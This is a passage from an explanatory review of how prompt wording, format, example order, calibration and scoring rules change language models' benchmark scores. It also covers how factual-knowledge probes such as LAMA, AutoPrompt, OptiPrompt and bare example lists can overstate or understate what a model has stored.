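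### Calibration

A tester needs reviews with known labels to find that cut-off. Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which estimates the shift without labelled reviews. The tester replaces only the final question in the prompt with text that has no content, such as "N/A". Since "N/A" is neither a good review nor a bad one, any preference in the answer must come from the prompt or from the model's general habits. The tester then divides each option's probability for the real question by its probability for "N/A", and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

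With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 per cent probability of being positive. Suppose that a new review then gets 55 per cent:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Probability for the new review | 55% | 45% |
| New review divided by "N/A" | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| Rescaled | 43% | 57% |

The correction changes the answer from positive to negative because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the review than for an empty input. With two options, it in effect raises the cut-off for "positive" from 50 to 61.8 per cent.

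In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three empty inputs: "N/A", a blank string and a marker that some models use for a hidden word. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over five random sets of examples:

| Test | GPT-3 weights | Examples | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| Film reviews | 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0 | 82.0 |
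| Film reviews | 175 billion | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Facts (LAMA) | 175 billion | 0 | 23.5 | 30.1 |
| Facts (LAMA) | 175 billion | 4 | 62.0 | 61.8 |

The correction helped most where the uncorrected score was poor. In some tests, the small model with the correction beat the large one without it, by up to 19.3 points. Someone who compared only the uncorrected scores would have attributed the difference between the models to the large one's greater knowledge. In tests of factual knowledge, the correction raised the large model's score when the prompt had no examples but made no difference when the prompt had four, which suggests that the examples had already fixed whatever problem the correction addresses.

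Calibration has limits. The result depends on the choice of empty input. On film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5 per cent without correction, 69.1 when the empty input was the word "the", and 79.3 when it was a string of random letters. The method also assumes that, without any information, every option should be equally likely, which is false for birthplaces. More people come from London than from Vilnius, so a model that gives "N/A was born in" a higher probability of ending in "London" may be reflecting the facts. Dividing by that probability removes accurate background information along with the bias. This may suit a tester who wants to know what a model has stored about one particular person, since it takes away credit for guessing a big city. It would not catch guesses based on a person's name, like those that Adolphs and colleagues suspected in BERT, because "N/A" doesn't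 suggest a nationality.

### Order

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of changing only the order of the examples. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. When the same model classified film reviews using the same examples, some orders gave accuracies above 85 per cent and others about 50. With a good order, one version of GPT-2 passed 90 per cent, about as well as models trained on more than 60,000 labelled reviews.

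Adding more examples raised average accuracy but did not reliably reduce the effect of order. Order mattered less in larger models, but only on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9 per cent on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. It averaged 71.2 per cent when classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

Lu and colleagues found that good orders don't carry over from one model to another. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with a GPT-2 of 1.5 billion weights and 51.6 per cent with a GPT-2 of 0.8 billion. They also ranked all 24 orders by accuracy for each model. The correlation between the rankings for the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion weights was 0.05, so the best order for one is almost no help in predicting the best order for the other. Simple patterns, such as alternating positive and negative examples,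 didn't transfer either. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effects of example order and example choice, likewise reports that universally good orders are hard to identify.

Giving two models the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the order of the examples may happen to suit one of them. Recency bias can't fully explain the effect of order, since it would make the same label patterns good or bad for every model.

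Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every input the same label. Calibration should correct this kind of error, and it did raise accuracy a good deal, but Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied widely between orders. Either the empty input gives only a rough estimate of the shift, or some orders also make the model worse at telling the classes apart.

They proposed choosing an order without labelled data. The model first continues each version of the prompt, inventing new reviews as it goes. The tester discards the labels that come with these reviews and has the model label them again under every order. An order that makes it call almost everything positive is probably a bad one, so the tester prefers orders with evenly spread labels, as measured by the entropy:

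```
entropy = − Σ_v  p(v) × log2 p(v)
```

Here p(v) is the share of the invented reviews that get label v. A 90 to 10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a 55 to 45 split has 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. For the GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, choosing orders this way raised average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8 per cent to 81.8. Orders chosen with the true labels reached 86.1. The 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 gained much less, rising from 78.0 to 80.2, although 89.8 was possible.

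Evenly spread labels can still be wrong. If an order of examples made the model reverse every label, the labels would be spread just as evenly. And if nine tenths of the real reviews are favourable, the method favours the wrong orders, because it selects for an even split.

### Prompts chosen with the answers in hand

Choosing the best prompt is easy with plenty of questions whose answers are known. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that many researchers who described learning from a handful of examples had used much larger labelled sets to choose the prompt's wording and the number of examples. Perez and colleagues called this "tuned" few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, the examples in the prompt are the only labelled data available.

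To measure the difference, Perez and colleagues collected up to 16 wordings for each of the 41 kinds of fact in LAMA, such as where a person was born, and tested nine models with 82 million to 175 billion weights. They used only five labelled examples. One way to choose a wording with so little data is cross-validation. The tester hides one of the five answers, puts the other four examples in the prompt and records the probability the model gives to the hidden answer. The tester repeats this for all five and picks the wording with the best overall result. To keep the order of the examples from affecting the choice, Perez and colleagues averaged over all 120 possible orders of the five.

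On average, the chosen wordings did 5 to 7 points worse than the best ones. They closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average wording and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a random pick. For most of the models, it had only about a 56 per cent chance of finding a better-than-average wording, and about a quarter of the time it lowered the score by some 13 points. The researchers concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what language models could do with a few examples.

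Whether the same criticism applies to elicitation depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to measure how well a model learns from five examples, the tester shouldn't use hundreds of others to pick the prompt. But picking a wording with labelled data is less of a problem when testing what the model has stored, because the choice can hardly supply the answers. A choice among 16 wordings carries at most four bits of information, far too little to encode the birthplaces of a hundred people.

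Choosing the best-scoring wording can still inflate the score by luck. Suppose that 16 wordings each give the right answer half the time, independently of the others. On 120 questions, the best of them will score about 58 per cent on average. A tester can avoid this error by choosing the wording on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. That requires known answers, which nobody has for the hardest elicitation problems. In those cases the tester is in the position of true few-shot learning and can't expect to find the best prompt.

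### Layout

Layout has even less to do with the question than order does. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built a tool called FormatSpread to measure the effect of layout. They kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the spacing, capital letters, separators such as colons and line breaks, and numbering style. Rules restricted the formats to ones a person might use. For each task, the "spread" is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

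They ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on models from the LLaMA 2 and Falcon families and on GPT-3.5. With just ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. Some single changes had huge effects:

| Change to the format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
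| Label two sentences A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Write "comment" and "answer" without capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The task in the top row is to say which of four kinds of stereotype a passage concerns. Random guessing would average about 25 per cent, so ignorance alone can't explain a score of 4.3 per cent. Something was steering the model towards wrong options under that format.

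The largest spread in the paper is 87.6 points, for a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B with one example in the prompt and 320 formats to choose from. The 76 points often quoted as the maximum is the abstract's figure for LLaMA-2-13B. The median spread for the compressed 70B model was 17.1 points. GPT-3.5, also with 320 formats, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. Each spread is the gap between the best and worst formats tested, which grows as more formats are tried, so these figures don't describe the error to expect from one ordinary format.

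Sclar and colleagues found no obvious way to improve a format step by step. When they made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the accuracies were shuffled at random. A good format for one model was also not usually good for another. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that the losing model would win by at least 2 points under a different format.

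### Wording

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did something similar for instructions. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks from two benchmarks and checked the results by hand, which left about 240 versions per task for one benchmark and 175 for the other. For 14 tasks from a third benchmark, they used 7 to 12 versions per task that other researchers had written by hand. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. It did not test the effect of examples, so its results apply only to the instruction that may precede them.

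Rankings of models often depended on the wording. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one instruction and ninth under another with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank identically under every instruction and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. Agreement was strong on only two of the 25 tasks with machine-written instructions. Changing a single word could have opposite effects on closely related models. In requests for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of one Flan-T5 model by 28 points and raised that of a larger one by 46.

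In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the benchmarks' original instructions produced higher scores than the average rewrite in 72.5 per cent of cases. A published score may therefore be higher than a user would get with different phrasing.

### A stray space

It is rarely clear why a small change in layout matters, but in January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues traced one case to a space at the end of the prompt. They had asked Llama 3.1 base models to judge whether answers were true or false, using a prompt format from an earlier study that ended with a space. The most likely next tokens were mostly numbers, although the answer should have been "True" or "False".

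The cause is how Llama divides text into tokens. It usually attaches the space between two words to the start of the second word, so " Paris", with its space, is one token. After "The capital of France is", the model can produce that token. If the prompt already ends with a space, the model would need to produce "Paris" without one, but in training text a separate space is rarely followed by a word. Numbers are the exception, so a lone space makes a number likely to come next. Given "The capital of France is " with the trailing space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres from Spain.

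Removing the space improved results slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had examples with random labels. Shrivastava and colleagues also scored about 75 per cent without examples on a test where the earlier study had reported about 65, and thought the prompt format might be part of the reason. The earlier study had used its lower score as the baseline for measuring how much a cleverer method could elicit, and a baseline from a weak prompt makes such a method look better than it is.

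The problem was obvious from the list of likely next tokens, though no one would have noticed it by reading the prompt. If most of the probability is on tokens that can't be answers, the prompt hasn't conveyed the task, and comparing the options' tiny probabilities is unlikely to reveal much about what the model knows.

### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Most of these studies scored the models with fixed rules, in which a program either compares the probabilities of the options or searches the model's text for the expected string. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rules cause much of the apparent sensitivity, because they mark correct answers as wrong when the form is unexpected.

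In one of Mizrahi and colleagues' tasks, the model must say which of two words rhymes with a third. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8 per cent with a comma before the two words and 85 per cent with a colon. A model that couldn't recognise rhymes would still get about 50 per cent by guessing, so it is more likely that the comma led text-davinci-002 to reply in a form that the scoring program rejected.

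Hua and colleagues wrote 12 templates for each of six benchmarks and tested seven chat models, four open and three commercial. They scored the answers once with fixed rules and once with a language model as judge. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched. Fixed rules can fail when, for example, a multiple-choice template requires an answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that complies will start with "I", so the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at that point are a poor guide to its choice.

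With the judge, most of the variation between templates disappeared. The lower three rows give the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Measure | Fixed rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| Agreement of rankings, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
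| Agreement of rankings, OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Agreement of rankings, GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under fixed scoring rules. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, but with 12 templates that would require a standard deviation of at least 0.035, which is more than the paper reports. A range of 0.017 would fit.) The scores of Llama 2, a model of the generation that Sclar and colleagues tested, also varied much less under the judge, so newer models don't fully explain the improvement. On the mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's, so a language model isn't always needed for stable scoring.

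The same problem arose in a study on a different topic. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a system that improves a model's accuracy by using a small network to choose which layers to skip or repeat for each question. They found that the network improved accuracy only by repairing the format of the answers. When the prompt already fixed the format, the network's first choice was always to run the layers in the normal way.

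For plain questions to chat models, Hua and colleagues make a strong case that average accuracy depends much less on the template than earlier work suggested. Their evidence is weaker for few-shot prompts. They changed the examples only on the mathematics benchmark, one of six, and changed the wording at the same time. They didn't test the order of the examples or any base models. Better scoring also couldn't remove the biases that Zhao and colleagues described. If a model labels a good review "negative" because the last example was negative, its answer is clear and in the expected form, and any judge will mark it wrong.

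Even for plain questions, some results vary with the template in ways the averages don't show. To check the judge, three students marked Gemma 2's replies to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates. For 26 of the questions (52 per cent), the replies were all right or all wrong. For the other 24, at least one template changed whether the model was right. Hua and colleagues present the figures for this measure as high, and requiring the same result from all 12 templates is a strict test. The agreement statistic they report implies that two templates picked at random would disagree on at most about one question in six.

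The average stays steady because roughly as many answers become right as become wrong when the template changes. The average is therefore good enough for comparing models, but a single template can't establish whether a model has stored a particular fact, because another template might give the opposite result. A change in the result can also be a sign of guessing. A model of this size is probably guessing on many graduate-level questions, and a guess changes more easily than a firmly stored answer. On the easier ARC-Challenge, 86 per cent of the questions gave the same result under every template.

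### Underspecified prompts

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that much of the sensitivity comes from prompts that give too little information. Many studies of sensitivity use prompts in the style of the GPT-3 paper, which show a text and leave a blank for the answer without naming the task or the permitted labels. It is unsurprising that small changes affect the reply when the prompt leaves this information out.

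They compared ten bare prompts with ten that gave clear instructions and listed the possible labels, using five open models in both base and chat versions. On multiple-choice questions, results typically varied by 20 to 30 per cent under the bare prompts and by 2 to 3 per cent under the full instructions. The low probabilities that models gave the labels after bare prompts help to explain the difference. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, they ranged from about one in a hundred thousand to one in 10^31. Picking the more probable of two such unlikely labels always produces an answer, but it may be little better than random. Prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities tended to get higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but only 0.337 for LLaMA-2-13B.

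On a test of news topics, though, prompts with instructions did worse than bare prompts for every model. Adding two examples per class was the most consistent remedy, raising accuracy and reducing variation for both kinds of prompt. Calibration helped almost as much, but combining it with examples was only slightly better than using examples alone. Pecher and colleagues took this to mean that the two methods address the same problem. That interpretation also fits the LAMA results, where calibration made no difference once the prompt had four examples.

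So examples both reduce sensitivity and add to it. They remove the uncertainty about the task, which is large in a bare prompt, but their labels and order introduce smaller biases. Pecher and colleagues measured only the benefit, since they varied the wording around the examples and not the examples themselves. They also did not test single-character changes, such as the ones in FormatSpread.

They argue that a model can do the task internally whatever the prompt, even when it fails to output the result, but their evidence is mixed. They trained a separate classifier to read the correct label from the activations in each layer. On simple tasks, the classifier did about equally well with bare prompts and full instructions, but on multiple-choice questions it did about 10 per cent worse with bare prompts. A vague prompt therefore seems to affect how the model processes multiple-choice questions,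 as well as the form of its answers.

### Changes that the score does not show

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for effects on that processing in 50 open models. They made trivial changes to multiple-choice prompts, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and measured how the contributions of different groups of words changed. To find the joint contribution of "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand", for instance, they masked words and computed:

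```
I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)
```

Here v is the log-odds the model gives the correct answer. The result is positive if the two words together favour that answer more than they do separately, as they should when the phrase means "beginner". When a trivial change altered the model's answer, about half of the important contributions switched from favouring the correct answer to opposing it, or the reverse. Even when the answer stayed the same, most contributions changed sign or at least doubled or halved.

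Models were less sensitive by this measure if they were larger, had further training to follow instructions, or were given examples in the prompt. The last result agrees with Pecher and colleagues. However, part of Hua and colleagues' objection applies here, because the measure uses the probability of the correct answer token. A template that leads the model to begin its reply with a different word will change that probability without changing the answer that follows. It is also unclear how much the internal changes matter when they cancel out and leave the answer unchanged.

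Sadrieh (2026), in the July master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and split the variation in their results by source. On average, 54 per cent of the variation came from particular combinations of template and question, and on some tasks more than 70 per cent did. Templates were rarely best or worst for every question. This is the pattern behind the GPQA Diamond result, where the total stayed nearly the same while individual answers changed. The template with the highest overall score can therefore still be the wrong one for a particular question.

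## Testing which facts a model has stored

If the best template differs from one question to the next, a count of the facts a model has stored depends on how the tester asks for them. Since 2019, researchers have tried to make these counts more accurate, first by searching for better wording and later by replacing the wording with examples. Both approaches raised the scores, but researchers have found it harder to show that the extra correct answers came from facts the models had stored.

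### Fill-in sentences

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, the test that most of this work uses. Each fact in LAMA consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Dante", "born in" and "Florence". The researchers wrote one template for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in ___", and had the model rank about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the blank correctly. They restricted answers to single tokens because scoring longer answers involves extra choices that could obscure the result.

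The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts about 41 relations, taken from the public database Wikidata. The larger version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3 per cent of them, among the first ten for about 60 per cent, and among the first hundred for about 80 per cent. It scored 74.5 per cent on capitals but only 24.3 per cent on relations that can have several right answers, such as which countries share a border. Some misses were narrow. BERT rated Rome only slightly more probable than Florence as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, but the answer was Florence, so the fact was counted as unknown.

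A method that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 per cent, only about ten points below BERT. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might also succeed by associating words that often occur together. They still treated its score as a lower bound on what it knows, because other templates worked better for some relations. Adolphs and colleagues later did the same.

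### Searching for better prompts

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) describes an early attempt to raise this lower bound with alternative templates, found by mining text and paraphrasing. Using the best single template for each relation raised the smaller BERT's score on LAMA from 31.1 to 34.1 per cent.

*AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program that writes the prompts. It puts five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank, using the same ones for every subject in a relation. The triggers start as placeholders. For one trigger at a time, the program estimates which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of the right answers on a set of training facts, tries the most promising ones, and keeps the best. It repeats this many times. The resulting prompts are rarely grammatical. The prompt for the kind of music the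 pianist Hall Overton played was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___".

These prompts raised BERT's score to 43.3 per cent, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than previously estimated. They used up to 1,000 training facts per relation, none of which were in the test. They also banned proper nouns and any word that was an answer in the training facts, to stop the program from putting common answers into the prompt.

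### What the search learns

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, scored higher still, at 48.6 per cent, with a method called OptiPrompt. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and OptiPrompt adjusts the prompt's numbers directly, so its prompts need not correspond to real words. The researchers then asked whether BERT had stored all these extra facts. The lower-bound argument assumes that the training facts do not help predict the test facts. Learning that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

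They tested this assumption with two simple programs that contained no language model. One always gave each relation's most common answer in the training facts, and scored 17.3 per cent on LAMA. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also used the words in the subject's name, and scored 24.6 per cent. It learned that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. Some relations have one answer that is much more common than the others. For example, Antarctica is the answer to 72 per cent of the questions about continents.

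To test whether a prompt search could exploit such regularities, Zhong and colleagues ran it on a network with BERT's design but random weights, and so no stored facts. OptiPrompt still got about 20 per cent of the answers right. AutoPrompt got none, but this doesn't show that it can't exploit the regularities, because searching an untrained network is harder. On the trained BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time. For the position a person held, its prompt was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", which BERT completed with "bishop" for everyone in the test. The ban on answer words had not excluded words that suggest the answer.

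Even small edits can have this effect. When one of the paraphrased templates changed "has the position of ___" to "has the position of a ___", the share of people for whom BERT answered "bishop" rose from 9.5 to 50.9 per cent. The true share was 27.3 per cent.

Five tokens chosen freely from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 can carry about 74 bits of information, while a choice among 16 wordings, which Perez and colleagues used, carries at most four. Seventy-four bits are far too few to encode a thousand separate answers but more than enough to specify the most common one. A prompt can therefore raise a score without containing the answer to any particular question.

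To see how much this mattered, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA in two. They called a fact "easy" if Naive Bayes, or a BERT with some or all of its weights randomised and then retrained on the training facts, could predict it. The rest were "hard". These are the smaller BERT's scores, in per cent correct:

| Facts | Written by hand | Mined and paraphrased | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
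| Easy | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt scored 26.7 points higher than the handwritten prompts on the easy facts but only 2.4 points higher on the hard ones. OptiPrompt scored 8.7 points higher on the hard facts, so it probably did retrieve more of what BERT had stored. The division into easy and hard facts is only a rough guide, because BERT may have stored an easy fact, such as who makes a BMW, and a hard fact may follow some pattern that the simpler models missed. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, adds that some optimised prompts may work better because they resemble the text the model was trained on, which would be a legitimate improvement.

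### Guesses, types and leaks

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, argued that even BERT's score with handwritten prompts came largely from guessing. They built a second test with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but made every answer to a relation equally common. The larger BERT's score fell from 30.4 per cent on LAMA to 16.5 per cent on the new test, but its answers were distributed similarly. On average, the five answers it gave most often for a relation made up 58 per cent of its predictions on LAMA and 52 per cent on the new test, where the five most common correct answers covered only 8 per cent of the questions. The distribution was also similar when the researchers hid the subject, as in "___ was born in ___".

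Guessing may not explain the whole fall. A test with evenly spread answers contains more obscure places, which BERT probably knows less about. BERT's 16.5 per cent is also far above the average of 1.7 per cent it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each relation.

Some prompts scored higher without being better questions. For where people had worked, "was born in ___" scored 40.3 per cent and "used to work in ___" only 11.0. Cao and colleagues found that prompts did better when the answers they produced with no subject matched the distribution of answers in LAMA. Some of the handwritten templates were also faulty. For citizenship, "is ___ citizen" scored zero, while "returned to ___" scored 43.6 per cent. The natural way to complete the first is with an adjective, such as "Danish", but the correct answers in LAMA are names of countries, so part of that gain came from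 correcting the form of the answer.

They then tested the effect of examples by putting ten random facts about the same relation before each question, leaving out any that had the same answer as the question. The score rose from 30.4 to 36.2 per cent. Nearly 12 per cent of the answers changed from wrong to right, and about 6 per cent from right to wrong.

Most of the improvement from adding examples came from BERT giving the right type of answer. For each relation, the researchers used Wikidata's categories to find the narrowest type, such as "city", that covered more than 80 per cent of the answers. They then checked where the right answer ranked among words of that type. Adding examples raised its rank for 33 per cent of questions, lowered it for 31 per cent and left it unchanged for 35 per cent, so the examples gave BERT almost no help in choosing among answers of the same type.

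Cao and colleagues saw this as evidence against treating BERT as a reliable source of facts. The examples do help testers, because they make the question clearer without supplying the fact. But they also improve BERT's guesses. Once BERT is choosing only among cities, the city it predicts most often will sometimes be right, even if it has stored nothing about the person.

When the researchers put a retrieved passage before each question, BERT's accuracy rose from 34.8 to 64.1 per cent where the passage contained the answer and fell from 25.4 to 23.3 per cent where it didn't. Blanking out the answer in the passage removed only part of the benefit. Most of the remaining gain came from passages in which BERT could predict the missing word from the rest of the text, for example from other places a person had lived. A prompt can therefore leak the answer even if it doesn't contain the answer word.

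### A list with no question

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, tried to avoid these problems by removing the question. They objected that a freely chosen prompt can give away information. An earlier study had found that "is elected ___" worked better than "has the position of ___" for positions held, but "elected" narrows the choice by ruling out unelected posts such as professor. They also objected that a prompt tests whether a model understands an instruction as well as whether it has stored the fact, and that the best prompt for one model may not suit another.

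Their method gives the model only a list of subjects and objects that share a relation, followed by a new subject:

```
Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein
```

The model has to work out from the pairs that it should give a birth year. For the main tests, they used 50 random pairs. They scored the answers in two ways. In open generation, the model writes a fixed number of tokens, and the answer counts as correct if it appears among them. In the multiple-choice version, the program calculates the probability of each of 100 options, one token at a time:

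```
P(option | list) = P(token 1 | list) × P(token 2 | list, token 1) × ...
```

If a model splits "1939" into "19" and "39", and gives "19" a probability of 0.9 and then "39" a probability of 0.5, the option gets the product, 0.45. The option with the highest probability is the model's answer. A random pick from the 100 options would be right 1 per cent of the time. The 99 wrong options are correct answers to other questions about the same relation, so they are usually of the right type. This removes most of the advantage that Cao and colleagues had traced to the type of answer.

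A list and a sentence respond to bad examples very differently. Wu and colleagues illustrated this with the physicist Peter Grünberg, who was born in 1939, using the 7-billion-weight Llama 2:

| Prompt | Examples before Grünberg's name | Year the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| "... was born in" | None | 1939 |
| "... was born in" | Two true | 1939 |
| "... was born in" | Two false | 1939 |
| "... was born in" | Two about unknown authors | 1939 |
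| Bare list | One true | 2007 |
| Bare list | Four true | 1939 |
| Bare list | Four, of which three false | 2007 |
| Bare list | Four about unknown authors | 2022 |

In the sentences, the words "was born in" specify the relation, and the examples only show that the answer should be a year. In the list, the pairs must also convey the relation, and a single pair failed to do that. The model's answer, 2007, is the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize, so the model may have stored his birth year but given a different year connected with his name.

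### Why false examples do more harm than unknown ones

Wu and colleagues examined this more closely with a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years. They measured the probability that Mistral 7B, another open model, gave to each correct year, given the pairs before it. The probability rose along the list and levelled off at about 0.85. They then replaced 40 of the pairs with invented people and invented years. The model gave those years probabilities near zero, but its predictions for the real laureates around them hardly changed. When they gave 40 real laureates the wrong years, the probabilities of the correct years for the other laureates fell sharply. In both cases, it made little difference whether the bad pairs were scattered or in one block.

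The Bayesian account of in-context learning offers an explanation. If the model has stored Einstein's birth year as 1879, then "Einstein 1872" is evidence that the list does not give birth years, or that it contains errors. A predictor that has seen one false year in five should give the next correct year a lower probability. An invented person with an invented year contradicts nothing the model has stored, so it leaves the model's estimate of the relation almost unchanged. This works only if enough of the other pairs are familiar. When all four people were unknown, as in the last row of the table, nothing in the list pointed to birth years. (The researchers describe the bare list as relying on task learning, although the relation itself is one the model already knows.)

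This result is useful because a tester can't know in advance which example facts a model has stored. A few unfamiliar facts will do little harm, but errors in the database could lower the score for facts the model does know. The model also gave the invented people's birth years negligible probabilities, which suggests that it can't guess birth years from names alone. But this check covers only birth years, and a real year might fit a name better than an invented one does.

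### How much of the gain comes from removing the question

For 12 relations and four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, Wu and colleagues compared their lists with three random human-written prompts and three random mined prompts per relation. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

| Scoring | Human-written prompts | Mined prompts | Bare list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open generation | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
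| Multiple choice | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The list's lead over human-written prompts shrinks from 16 points in open generation to 7 in multiple choice. In open generation, a model can have the answer stored and still write something else first, so much of the list's advantage there came from showing the model what kind of answer to give.

The mined prompts were weak baselines. They included "[subject] rock band from" for capitals and "[subject] 113" for manufacturers. Some human-written prompts were also odd, such as those listed for manufacturers, which are about the music label that represents the subject. The researchers drew the prompts at random, so the comparison shows that a list beats a typical prompt from these collections, but not that it beats a good one.

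The list also had 50 examples, while the prompts it was compared with had none. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by inserting the human-written and mined phrases between the subjects and objects in the list. The bare list did as well as these versions, and better for some models. Evidently a phrase adds little once a model has 50 pairs, at least for this relation. The list's advantage in the main comparison may therefore come from the examples rather than the absence of a question.

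The design restricts the tester a good deal, because the pairs are random, there is no wording to adjust, and every model gets the same list. The researchers say the design eliminates prompt hacking, and with it the risks of overfitting and of giving information away. But the list is still a prompt, and the tester has to choose its length, order and separators, the date format and the wrong options. A list can also give information away. If most of the 50 people in a list about native languages speak French, the list favours "French" for the next person, just as "elected" favours "president". If the product names in a list contain their makers' names, the model can learn to copy part of the subject.

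Zhong and colleagues' untrained network would not reveal this problem, because a network with random weights can't learn a pattern from a list. A simple program that is given the same 50 pairs and always picks the most common answer would be a better comparison than the 1 per cent expected from a random pick. Some of the scores suggest that models had clues. Models averaged 99 per cent on publication dates, compared with 67 per cent on birth dates and 28 per cent on composers, and they are unlikely to store almost every publication date. They may have benefited from answer options in different date formats, or from subjects whose names include the year.

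### Comparing models with the list

Because the list needs no adjustment, Wu and colleagues could use it to compare 49 open models on 20,000 facts about 50 relations. Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. Models further trained as assistants nearly always scored lower than their base models. Scores fell from 84.6 to 73.9 per cent for the largest Llama 2, and from 74.9 to 51.1 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. The researchers warn that such training may damage stored knowledge. But a bare list suits a base model better than a chat model, so the chat model may still store some facts that the list no longer brings out.

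The paper also reports that in some families the largest model knew less than half of the facts that the smallest one knew. For Pythia, the figure was 40 per cent. That would be very strange, because the largest Pythia model got 65 per cent of all the facts right, so it should have got about 65 per cent of the smallest model's facts right even if its correct answers were unrelated to the smallest model's. The same mismatch appears in all six families in the comparison. The figures would make sense if they were calculated the other way round, as the share of the largest model's correct answers that the smallest model also got right. If so, they don't show that large models lack facts that small ones have.

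### When the methods disagree

Other methods are meant to show, for each question, whether a model knows the answer. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tests six of them on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects (the MMLU benchmark) and everyday situations (HellaSwag). Two check whether the model's confidence is above a threshold, using either the probability of the answer or a confidence score that the model states. Another trains a classifier on the model's activations. Of the other three, one asks the model whether its answer is right, one asks whether it needs more information, and one adds "none of the above" to the options.

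The researchers changed each prompt in ways that should not affect what a model knows. They added spaces or typing errors, shuffled the options, or put a simple example before the question. To see whether a method still picked out the same questions, they calculated an overlap for each of its two verdicts, "knows" and "does not know":

```
overlap = questions given the verdict both times
          ÷ questions given the verdict at least once
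```

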